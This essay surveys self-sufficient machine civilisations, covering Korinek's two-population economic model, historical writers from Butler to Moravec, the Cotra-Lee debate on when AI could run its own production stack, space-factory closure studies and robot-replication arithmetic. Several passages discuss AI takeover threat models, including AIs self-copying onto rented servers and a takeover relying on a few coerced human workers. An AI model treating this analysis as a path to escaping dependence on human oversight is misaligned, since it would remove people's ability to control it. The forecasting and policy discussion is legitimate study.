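# Self-sufficient machine civilisations and the long-run future of humans beside them

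## Humans and machines as two populations in one economy

A self-sufficient machine civilisation is a hypothetical economy of AI systems, robots, factories and power plants that could maintain and enlarge itself without human work. None exists, because today's mines, power stations and chip factories all depend on people, at least for repairs. Since the 1860s, writers have asked what would happen to people living beside self-sufficient machines. The question is partly about engineering and partly about economics, because people and machines would draw on the same land and energy even without any hostility between them.

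"Civilisation" here means little more than a population with an industry. A machine population consists of AI systems and the physical industry they run on. This industry is the whole production stack, which includes everything needed to make and run machines, from mines and power plants to chip factories, robots and software. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more of itself after every human had vanished (the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed a similar definition). The disappearance of humans is only a thought experiment, and a machine population could have this capacity for decades while people went on working alongside it.

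In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, the economist Anton Korinek (2018) models humans and machines as two populations in one economy. He imagines an observer from another galaxy who arrives on Earth, finds humans and machines busy with one another, and cannot tell which of them is in charge. Textbook economics treats humans as agents, who consume and supply labour, and machines as objects, which absorb investment and supply the services of capital. Korinek drops this distinction and treats both as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves, improve or multiply, and that supply something to production. A worker's groceries and a robot's electricity then become the same sort of expense. This is a choice about how to model the economy and does not depend on machines having interests or rights.

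### What self-sufficiency is not

A machine can be intelligent without being self-sufficient, though discussions of advanced AI often treat the two as the same. In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) noted that Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top hundred players, while robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. A machine that cannot pick up a chess piece cannot replace its own circuit boards either. It is also conceivable that machines could sustain themselves with little intelligence, since a meadow renews itself with even less. In John W. Campbell's 1934 story "Twilight", people have long ago switched off the machines that could think, and nobody remembers how to restart them, as Jeff Delgado's entry on *Twilight* records. The remaining machines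 carry on with their tasks across the planet and the solar system, according to Black Gate's *The Real "Twilight"*.

Autonomy of goals depends on who sets the ends. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business article on Korinek's work, defines an intelligent agent as a computer system that behaves autonomously, senses its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals. A share-trading program can meet all these criteria without being able to mend a cable. Even if it copied itself away from its owners and traded for its own purposes, it would stop when the data centre's technicians stopped replacing failed drives. In Moravec's imagined companies, by contrast, robots do all the mining, manufacturing and research, but human customers, tax laws and rules built into the software determine what the companies are for. He thought that engineers could build a robot to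 enjoy that role.

Consciousness, the capacity to feel or experience anything, is easier to rule out as a requirement for self-sufficiency. Korinek observed that absorbing resources does not require it, and computer viruses already take up computing power and copy themselves, though no one supposes that they feel anything. Nor does consciousness make a being self-sufficient, since a conscious patient on a ventilator depends on other people for every breath. A conscious machine, if engineers ever made one, might be just as dependent. Its consciousness would matter a great deal to how people ought to treat it but would have little bearing on whether it could run a steelworks.

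That leaves takeover, the seizure of control from humans. Two well-known works of fiction show machines that have control but are not self-sufficient. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in identical rooms, and the Machine and its committees decide who may become a parent and who may die. Then the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, falls into disrepair. Nobody alive understands the whole system, and the Machine and its dependants perish together. The robots in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", also lack self-sufficiency. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) recounts how the rebellious robots surround the factory, but the humans inside hold the only copy of the formula for the robots' living material. Without it, the robots will die out when the current models fail, even if they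 win the war. Moravec described self-sufficiency without takeover, with human voters taxing an industry that no longer employs them.

Evidence for any one of these things is therefore poor evidence for self-sufficiency. For example, a program's rising scores on reasoning tests alone are weak evidence that machines could keep a copper mine open.

### The economics in plain words

Production turns inputs into output. The inputs are labour, machines, materials, energy and land. People can make more of some of these, such as machines. An input of which nobody can make more is a fixed resource, or in economists' language an "irreproducible factor". Land is the usual example. Energy is a less tidy one, since anyone can build another solar farm, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth has a ceiling. Korinek puts the pieces together in one line:

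Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T)

Y is output, Lₕ and Lₘ are the amounts of human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ are how productive each is, and T is the fixed resource. F stands for the available technology, the recipe that turns the inputs into output. A second line says where the output goes:

xₕNₕ + xₘNₘ = Y

The economy has Nₕ humans and Nₘ machines. Each human absorbs xₕ of its output and each machine absorbs xₘ, and together the two populations absorb all of it. A person needs at least enough food, water and shelter to stay alive, and a machine needs at least enough electricity and spare parts to keep running. This minimum is called subsistence.

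Much depends on whether humans and machines are substitutes or complements. Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the work of the other, and complements when more of one makes the other more useful. A mechanical digger is a substitute for twenty men with shovels and a complement to its driver. A digger that could drive itself would be a substitute for the driver as well.

The equations show what is at stake in that. Set the number of humans to zero. The economy can then sustain its machines only if

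F(0, AₘLₘ, T) ≥ xₘNₘ

or, in words, if machines working alone on the fixed resource produce at least what they use up. If human labour is an indispensable complement at even one point in the production stack, the left-hand side is zero and the machines run down. If machines can substitute for people everywhere, the condition may hold. Korinek concluded that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. That is a result about a model. It says that nothing in the logic of production demands a human being, and it leaves open whether any real technology satisfies the inequality.

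An economy can be all human, all machine, or any of many mixtures in between. Korinek uses the term "absorption frontier" for all the combinations of human and machine numbers that an economy can sustain with given resources and technology. When machines are not very productive, each one consumes more than it adds, so the two populations compete and more machines mean fewer people. When machines are productive enough, they become what he calls symbiotic, and an economy with more machines can also support more people. Where a society ends up on the frontier depends on who controls the resources, whether through ownership or by force.

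The labour share, which is easily confused with the wage, is the part of total income paid for human work. It can fall while workers' earnings rise. If automation raises an economy's income from 100 to 300 and workers' earnings from 60 to 90, the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 30, but workers are 50 per cent better off, provided that prices have not moved against them. Earnings can also fall along with the share, so the share alone does not show whether workers are better or worse off.

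Machines also wear out. If a tenth of a stock of 1,000 machines fail each year, building 100 new ones a year keeps the stock level. If the machines can build 150, the stock grows by 5 per cent. If that percentage holds as the stock gets larger, the growth is exponential. Each year's increase is bigger than the last because there are more machines to do the building. A handy measure of such growth is the doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, or about 14 years at 5 per cent. Moravec wrote that machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, which is a doubling every two years, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. Physical industry has never sustained anything close to that pace, and a fixed resource limits such growth however fast it starts.

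### From Butler to Moravec

The idea that machines might form a population of their own is older than the computer. Taylor and Dorin trace it to industrial Britain, where Benjamin Disraeli, in his novel *Coningsby* (1844), marvelled at machines making machines. Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859) turned the observation into a theory. In 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, with human use playing the part that natural selection plays among animals, and that people were building their own successors. Humans, he wrote, would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

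Butler expected machines to treat humans well, as their domestic animals, because they would need people to feed them, doctor them and deliver their young. He applied the vanishing test too, writing that "were mankind to cease", the machines would be as badly off as humans without livestock, or worse. He was inconsistent about how long this dependence would last. He wrote that the breeding of machines "will remain always in our hands", but shortly afterwards allowed that machines may develop reproductive organs, because that would serve human interests. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and his mock-solemn tone makes it hard to know how much of this he meant. But the structure of his argument has lasted: human safety depends on machines needing people, and people have commercial reasons to reduce that need.

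In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler added that a complicated machine resembles a city or a society, and that machines reproduce collectively. A steam engine cannot produce another steam engine by itself, but red clover also needs bees to reproduce, and most ants in a colony never breed. On this view, self-sufficiency is a property of a whole industry rather than of a single robot.

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, presented a paper to a Cambridge debating club about a learning machine, made of wheels and bands, that might make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly, and those best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. The paper, which was not published until 1994, is an early description of machines competing for resources with no human choosing the winners.

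Forster added an account of how humans depend on machines. His characters have lost the strength and the knowledge to live without the Machine, so they die when it fails. One of them, Kuno, sees that the Machine keeps them alive only because it needs them: "if it could work without us, it would let us die". Butler had earlier presented machines' need for humans as a reassurance.

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal supplied the idea of separation in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929). He imagined hollow globes in space, about ten miles across, that would each house twenty or thirty thousand people, repair themselves and build more globes. As the globes multiplied, they would compete for sunlight and asteroid material until the pressure drove some colony out of the solar system. Bernal foresaw a division between altered and unaltered humans. A minority of scientists and like-minded people,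 perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would replace most of their bodies with machinery and leave the Earth. Space would suit them better, and he expected their need for food and other consumer goods to shrink quickly, which would give the two groups less to fight over. He gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance.

Bernal did not think the split would necessarily be friendly. There might not be room for both kinds in one world, in which case the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others. Colonising space could avoid this by leaving the Earth to the old humanity as a "human zoo", managed too well for its inhabitants to notice. In his own day, Bernal thought, the split was held back because science needed recruits and routine workers from the rest of society, and because scientists felt themselves to be part of humanity. He expected both ties to weaken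 with time. Both of his populations are human in origin, but his reasoning about mutual need applies to machines with little change.

In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines do all the productive work, which makes humans redundant, but the machines are not hostile. Humanity has dwindled in idleness, and the machines loyally defend the remaining people against invaders from space. Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* highlights the claim central to the plot, that machines can change far faster than living things. The machines eventually win, but the humans are gone, an outcome none of the machines wanted.

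Sixty years later, the roboticist Moravec brought the idea back to ordinary institutions. His machine economy grows out of existing firms, which can already legally own property and make contracts. They replace workers with machines because their competitors do. As human labour becomes unnecessary, factories move to sites that are cheap because people find them too hot, too dry or too poisonous. Research divisions later move into space, where a small "seed" sent to an asteroid could use local material and energy to grow into a facility of almost any size. Some divisions lose their parent companies and become independent. Together with people who have converted themselves into machines, they make up the robot descendants Moravec describes. These descendants spread more by rebuilding themselves than by having offspring. In his picture, the humans who stay behind live in a long retirement funded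 by taxes on the robots.

He also predicted general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, and robots with human-level reasoning between 2030 and 2040. He expected the first kind to spread through factories and homes by 2010, but they did not. This weakens his timetable more than his proposed mechanism, though it fits his own observation that seeing and handling things is much harder to automate than reasoning, and a machine population would have to do a great deal of seeing and handling.

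None of this history is evidence that a self-sufficient machine population will arise. Much of it is fiction, and Taylor and Dorin point out that nobody has yet built the large self-reproducing machines these writers imagined. Taylor and Dorin also found that Čapek was almost the only one to seriously consider whether humans might control how robots reproduce. Most of the other writers treated the outcome as the natural course of evolution, and so ignored ownership, law and policy.

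### Four questions

Can machines sustain themselves without human involvement at any stage of production? If they can, does their economy still need humans for anything, whether as workers, customers or savers who fund new factories? Can humans still support themselves in such an economy, where machines may bid for the same land and energy? Who decides how the output is divided?

Whether machines can sustain themselves does not determine whether people can earn a living or live well. Machines might sustain themselves while people still earn a living beside them, if the two remain complements or if resources are plentiful. People might lose every job and still live well on what they own or on benefits they vote themselves. Even if machines always need some human help, a small number of owners might use them to do without most other people. The engineering question comes first only because,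 if machines cannot sustain themselves, human labour keeps some of the bargaining power that Butler thought would protect it.

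## What a machine population needs to survive without people

Samuel Butler tested the independence of machines by imagining that mankind had ceased to exist. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has turned the same idea into a forecasting milestone. She wanted one that people would find harder to quibble over than "artificial general intelligence", which some think has already arrived. Her post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026) defines AI systems and their physical infrastructure as self-sufficient if, were all humans to die suddenly, they "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". "Indefinitely" means until they approach hard physical limits.

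To survive without people, AIs would first need robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace the power stations and buildings that keep their chips running, as Cotra explained in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. They would then need more chips, more buildings to house them and more electricity. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with the heat and pollution of their own industry, and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can bring down power grids. In January 2026 Cotra thought AI systems clearly could not yet do this.

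AIs that could run the whole production stack still fail the test if people have kept the jobs. Cotra gives the example of power stations in Planned Obsolescence. If humans are still building and maintaining them when humanity dies out, the AIs may struggle to deploy the necessary robots in time, although she allows that they might find a creative way out. The test therefore depends partly on what firms choose to do with AI, which could be seen as a flaw in a forecast about AI. Cotra regards it as an advantage, because she expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate themselves as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a gap of decades between the ability and its use disagrees with her about what will happen, not just about the definition.

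If AIs made all the decisions and a thousand unskilled people carried them out, wearing cameras and earpieces, the AIs would again fail to be self-sufficient, because they would have no one to do the physical work when the people died. Cotra raised this case in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, and both treated it as a weaker milestone that would come earlier. Lee thought it would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though with tens of millions of people rather than a thousand, and he hoped that people would not put up with it. Part of the arrangement has already existed on a small scale. At a Hyundai plant in Singapore, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), robot dogs followed workers and recorded what they did, and an AI system raised the alarm if a worker made a mistake.

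A harder case is a machine population with ten years' worth of spare parts and no way of making more. It could grow for a while, since AIs might compress themselves into smaller models and fit more copies onto the same chips. But a machine population lasts only if it builds replacements at least as fast as it loses machines, and this one builds none. It fails the test unless it can use the ten years to learn to make the missing parts. Whether ten years is enough depends on how much of the production stack is missing.

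It is easier for software to copy itself onto rented servers than to survive without people. Researchers test whether AI models can copy themselves this way without help, but a model that passes still depends on the people who run the servers.

Cotra chose her target partly because it bears on human extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also kill themselves. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) formalises this argument in a model where shocks keep damaging the AI population and people restore it. If the AIs depend entirely on people for restoration, a fall in human numbers leaves them less able to recover and so less able to do harm, and the human population never reaches zero. This dependence protects people only from extinction. Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still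 needing humans for key physical tasks. The protection also requires that the AIs cannot restore themselves, so it matters how much of the production stack still needs people.

### The production stack today

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, breaks the chain down into products and the inputs each one needs. A deployed model needs a trained model and computing power, which comes from chips. A chip combines logic, memory and packaging, and its makers need design software, lithography machines and other fabrication tools. Chips and data centres run on electricity, which depends on mined and refined minerals, and each mineral has its own supply chain.

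Mines are at the bottom of the stack. Chips begin as very pure quartz from specialised mines, and the rest of the stack needs copper, iron and dozens of other materials. Driverless trucks already haul ore at some large mines, but people still plan the digging, repair the machinery and deal with unforeseen problems. Lee points out that if the stack needs something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot.

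Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon and the silicon into thin discs called wafers. In a chip factory, or "fab", lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on the wafers. Lee, who says he does not know the industry well, supposes that machines already do most of the routine work in a fab and that people handle the exceptions, such as a machine that breaks down in the night. He describes thousands of specialists in Taiwan, home of the chip manufacturer TSMC, who know which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

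The finished chips go into data centres, where technicians install servers, replace failed parts and look after the cooling. Other crews maintain the power stations and the grid. Much of this work is done in scattered places that are hard to reach. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or move through crawl spaces to connect them.

Firm figures for all these steps are scarce. In a debate with Lee, Cotra asked how automated TSMC and the power stations are now, and said someone could take this on as a research project. Other kinds of manufacturing provide indirect evidence. Vedomosti reports that robots do about half the tasks at Hyundai's Singapore plant, which opened in 2023. Samsung plans to fully or almost fully automate its factories worldwide by 2030, with humanoid robots on the assembly lines and AI agents as foremen.

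Early plans for "unmanned" factories still included human staff. Freitas and Zachary (1981) described a robot factory that the Japanese company Fanuc was about to open as the first "unmanned" plant in the machinery industry. It was to have 100 supervisory staff, and 200 once its output had grown. A Japanese government study of the 1970s on "unmanned manufacturing" envisaged a crew of ten in place of about 750 workers. Such a reduction would transform a factory's economics, but the factory still could not run without people.

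Robots are the best documented of the things a machine population would need. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing because the robots could do little useful work.

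Humanoid output has kept rising. The Chinese firm AgiBot claims in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* that it shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 43.1 per cent of the world market. That implies a world total of about 22,500 in six months, well above Denain and Rivière's estimate for the whole of 2025. The counts are rough, however, and figures for Chinese shipments in 2025 include both 14,400 and about 18,000.

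Not every humanoid robot that has left the factory is doing a job, but City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes in unusual detail some that are. At ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, about a dozen humanoids load and move parts. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds to complete a cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At first the robots could not grip the parts steadily, and fixing this took about 15,000 practice grasps. Their success rate is now above 98 per cent. At some 90 cycles an hour, a 2 per cent failure rate would still leave each robot with nearly two failures an hour for someone to sort out. In a year the robots ran for around 1,000 hours. If that is the total for the whole group, together they worked about half the hours of one full-time worker.

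Car factories offer similar evidence. Vedomosti reports that a Figure 02 robot spent eleven months at BMW's plant in South Carolina placing parts in welding fixtures, and helped build more than 30,000 cars. Its successor, which arrived in June 2026, sorts mixed components onto trolleys. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus humanoid, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that this year's units are staying inside the company for testing and data collection, and that Elon Musk still calls reliability a central obstacle.

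Making robots also takes people. Denain and Rivière calculate that factories with a combined output of ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, or roughly one worker for every 80 to 250 robots made in a year. This figure excludes workers at suppliers, such as the makers of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, and the world currently makes enough for about half a million humanoids a year.

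The last step is repair, which all the others depend on. From 2021 Hyundai used robot dogs to check equipment for faults and look for oil spills, so machines can already detect some problems. Fixing them is harder, because every breakdown is a little different and the broken machine may be hard to reach. The humanoid robots now in factories mostly load, sort and carry.

### Closure, and why the last few per cent are hardest

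Engineers use the word "closure" for a factory's ability to make everything it consists of. The standard treatment comes from a 1980 NASA summer study, in which a team designed a factory for the Moon. It would land as a 100-ton "seed", dig up lunar soil, extract the elements it needed and build more of its own machinery under a roof of solar cells. The study's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), distinguishes three kinds of closure. A factory has matter closure if it can make all its own parts, energy closure if it can power the work, and information closure if it can control the work. A factory supervised by people on Earth lacks information closure even if it makes all its own parts.

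Complete closure is possible in principle. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that a machine in an abstract grid of cells could build a copy of itself. He also described a physical version, in which the machine floats in a sea of spare parts and picks out the ones it needs, but that version leaves out the difficult part, which is making the spare parts. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) argue that American industry proves closure of matter and energy can exist, because American factories as a whole can make more American factories. They call such a system self-replicating even though humans run it; Cotra's definition is stricter. For information closure, Freitas and Merkle point to computer viruses, which spread without anyone controlling them. This is much weaker evidence, because a virus only has to copy a file on a computer that somebody else built.

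Preliminary studies of manufacturing in space estimated that a factory could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs, though these factories would make other products rather than copies of themselves. The rest, called "vitamin parts", would have to come from Earth. These are mostly light things that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

One reason why the last few per cent are so hard is that some elements are rare. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery it made. For a given element n, the figure is

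Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Suppose that a fifth of the machinery is silicon and a thousandth is copper. Lunar soil is about 20 per cent silicon, so one kilogram of soil supplies nearly all the silicon for a kilogram of machinery. But the soil contains only about 14 parts of copper per million, and getting one gram of copper takes about 75 kilograms of it. A factory that processed only 15 kilograms could be 99.9 per cent closed by weight and still have only a fifth of the copper it needed for its wiring.

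The team's own results follow the same pattern. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry uses would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach full closure. A design with only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms. Yet in every case the team examined, the factory passed 90 per cent closure at between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team concluded that it might well be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest.

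*Are self replicating machines feasible* states that a self-replicating factory must make all its components and all the tools that make them. When designers add a machine to make a missing part, that machine may itself need parts the factory can't yet make. The list of parts eventually ends if each part requires, on average, less than one new part, and otherwise it grows forever. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make them quickly enough.

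Microchips are the worst case, because making a few ounces of them takes tons of equipment. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio of equipment to chips at about 35,000 to one. The designers of a lunar factory can plan to send chips from Earth, because they are light and cost little to launch. A self-sufficient AI population would have no one to send them, and it would need far more, because the AIs run on chips.

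The NASA team saw no logical obstacle to full closure. It also wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown".

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not would within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements rather than results from a formal model. Much of their disagreement is about physical bodies rather than cognitive ability. Lee had earlier written that he would not be surprised if AIs had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he doubted that they would have enough bodies to use them.

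Hands are part of the reason. The human hand has a great many touch sensors and moves very precisely, whereas today's robots can dance more easily than they can pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, said the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, and so cannot train robots on it. She also gave the usual reply, that a robot may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars, for example, make up for poor vision with radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder). Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. Denain and Rivière offer some support for this, noting that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has managed high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

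A recent result from the robot company Figure supports the same conclusion. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 per cent of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 per cent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. But the figures are the company's own, and robots that fail 44 per cent of these trials are far from being able to run a power station. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by adding bigger knobs.

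Lee finds durability a stronger argument. He notes that a human body with food and rest can work for decades in many conditions, whereas a prototype robot costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. He once watched small delivery robots driving around George Mason University in Virginia and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them is much bigger, but the robots are not everywhere. He suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are among the reasons.

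Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend once output was doubling every year and everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones. Lee accepted extrapolation for manufacturing costs, which fall fairly predictably as output grows, but not for repair. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, making more robots does not help much. How serious this is depends on who does the repairs, since weekly breakdowns would be tolerable if another robot could change the motor in an hour.

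Lee expects ten to twenty years to pass between the first robot with all the relevant human abilities and the manufacture of 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Denain and Rivière think that if demand exploded at the end of 2027, output of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. At ten million a year, making 100 million would take a decade, or less if output kept growing. That is near the fast end of Lee's range, and the estimate leaves out robots that help build robots. But it assumes that humanoids can already do most manual work, and Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether that will soon be true.

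A machine population would also need tacit knowledge, which people use without ever having written it down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks stayed, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs running again. Cotra replies, first, that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge because automating such work is profitable, and second, that the AIs may in any case be clever enough to work it out from textbooks and by trial and error. The first reply holds only if companies automate the specialists' jobs while the specialists are still there to learn from. The second depends on how well AI systems will learn, and in January Cotra still counted learning on the job among the things that AI agents did worse than people.

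In his most distinctive argument, Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a task with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot, repairing it or unloading a self-driving lorry. This remaining work is spread over every mine, forest and cable duct in the world, so a few thousand people in one place could not do it. Factory practice supports him so far. Vedomosti observes that a dedicated welding system is cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders. Humanoids have the advantage of being able to work in buildings and with tools that suit the human body.

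Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical tasks, by analogy with intellectual work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special methods, and then language models took on coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, after training on a very broad range of text. If physical work follows the same course, the variety of the remaining tasks will not matter. The analogy is reasonable, but the text already existed in enormous quantities, whereas comparable records of physical work have to come from robots or from people wearing sensors.

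Collier, Lee and Cotra discussed whether companies would have a financial incentive to automate fully. Collier thought the incentive was obvious for fabs. Lee was less sure, because a company would save thousands of salaries but the fabs might not run any faster. Cotra replied that the larger gain would come from building more fabs, since demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but wondered whether expansion is limited by a shortage of workers or of expertise that is hard to teach. Collier also pointed out that the incentive may be weaker for the many suppliers further up the chain. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra answers that AI companies can take over the slower parts of the stack and automate them themselves.

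The profit motive seems to support Cotra's view for most of the automation required and Lee's for the last part. Nobody earns money from a factory's ability to keep running after humans have died out. Firms automate a task when a machine does it more cheaply than a person, and while people are available, the last 1 per cent of tasks may never reach that point, just as the lunar designers might have found it cheaper to import their vitamin parts. So self-sufficiency would probably arrive as a by-product, once general-purpose robots had become cheaper than people even for odd jobs. A government worried about its supply chain, or an AI system trying to do without humans, might also pursue it deliberately.

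Cotra sees a possible alternative to robots. Very capable AI systems might direct laboratory research, by people and robots, that leads to tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Such machines would avoid much of the closure problem. Freitas and Merkle describe a design for a molecular arm with about fifty parts. An arm that made its own parts would weigh only about fifty times as much as each part, compared with a ratio of 35,000 to one for chip-making equipment. However, the arm exists only as a design, and the comparison doesn't show how to build the first one. Lee does not rule out this route, but he thinks it may need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, yet no one is close to building a bird that can land on a branch. Cotra finds it hard to assign this route a very low probability, which helps explain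 why her forecast is so much earlier than his.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robotic hands are and how many humanoids are being made, and she would push back her dates for the robot route if robotics stagnated. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and above all their cost and how easily they can be repaired. He would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were not very good. The production figures for 2026 are therefore some evidence for Cotra, though the evidence on reliability is still closer to what Lee expected.

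### Counting the people

In the debate, Cotra said the existing AI population needs tens of millions of people, though she called this a guess and it isn't based on a count. She would like to replace it with a detailed map of the production stack that records what humans and robots do at each step, and how many people, machines and power stations it takes to sustain millions of AIs. Researchers could then estimate how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time.

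Existing maps of the AI supply chain were made for other purposes. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts the relationships between companies into layers such as infrastructure, data and operations, and *Artificial Intelligence* measures how concentrated each market is. Neither estimates how many workers a chip factory could lose before it stopped running.

A proper count of the people AIs depend on would be difficult because, as Collier pointed out, chips and power are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Lithography engineers have to eat, so at present the AIs depend on farmers too. Once a machine could do an engineer's work, the AIs would no longer need a farmer to feed that engineer, and the total would fall by more than one. The count would also have to include how soon each group's absence would matter. Losing a power grid's operators might cause problems within hours,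 while losing the people who build new fabs would go unnoticed until the old fabs wore out.

Cotra wants to know how many people AIs would need because the number affects the risk of an AI takeover. If AIs need a million people, they need something like a society to cooperate, but if they need only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of defectors or coerced workers might be enough, long before the AIs are strictly self-sufficient.

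In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she proposes another yardstick, which is how much output would fall if the people were gone. She calls AI "adequate" in a sector when machines alone could still produce something. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the humans. Computer chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a chess program. AI is not yet adequate in farming, since tractors without farmers would grow no food.

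Cotra calls the last stage, when applied to the whole production stack, AI production supremacy. Human involvement would then make results worse for any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, from mining ore to launching a rocket. She expects AI research to reach supremacy before production as a whole does. She thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, might reach parity a couple of years after adequacy, and could reach supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and making enough robots. Lee thinks the installation and manufacturing would be the slow part.

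Production supremacy goes well beyond self-sufficiency, but production adequacy may not be enough for it. A stack is adequate in Cotra's sense if it makes any chips and robots at all without human help. Such a stack will still run down if its machines wear out faster than it can replace them.

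## When machines build enough machines to replace themselves

Machines that can build other machines will still die out if they build them too slowly. If machines last ten years on average, about a tenth of them wear out each year, so to maintain their numbers, each one has to contribute at least a tenth of a new machine a year, or one whole machine over its life. If nobody adds to them, a thousand machines that each contribute 0.09 of a new machine a year dwindle to about 370 in a century. At 0.11, they grow to about 2,700.

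### The production-feedback number

In *When will androids outnumber humans?*, Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026) worked out this threshold for humanoid robots. They adapted an equation originally used to describe how glass and similar materials settle over time, which describes growth when its sign is reversed.

Let a be the number of robots in billions, d the fraction of them that retires each year, and r the number of new robots that each robot helps to build in a year while the stock is still small. Robots may become more or less productive as their numbers rise. A larger stock could support more specialised factories and more repair shops, or it could run short of chips and copper. The model covers both possibilities with a single feedback number, K. It assumes that the logarithm of a robot's productivity changes in a straight line with the size of the stock, so that each robot helps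 to build r exp(Ka) new ones a year. Multiplying by the number of robots and subtracting those that retire gives

da/dt = a [r exp(Ka) − d]

The stock grows when r exp(Ka) is larger than d. Dividing the first by the second gives the production-feedback number:

P(a) = (r/d) exp(Ka)

A robot's average service life is 1/d, so P is the number of successors it would help to build in its lifetime if the stock stayed at its present size, the machine counterpart of replacement fertility. The stock grows by itself when P is above one, and when P is below one the paper calls robot-run production "retirement dominated".

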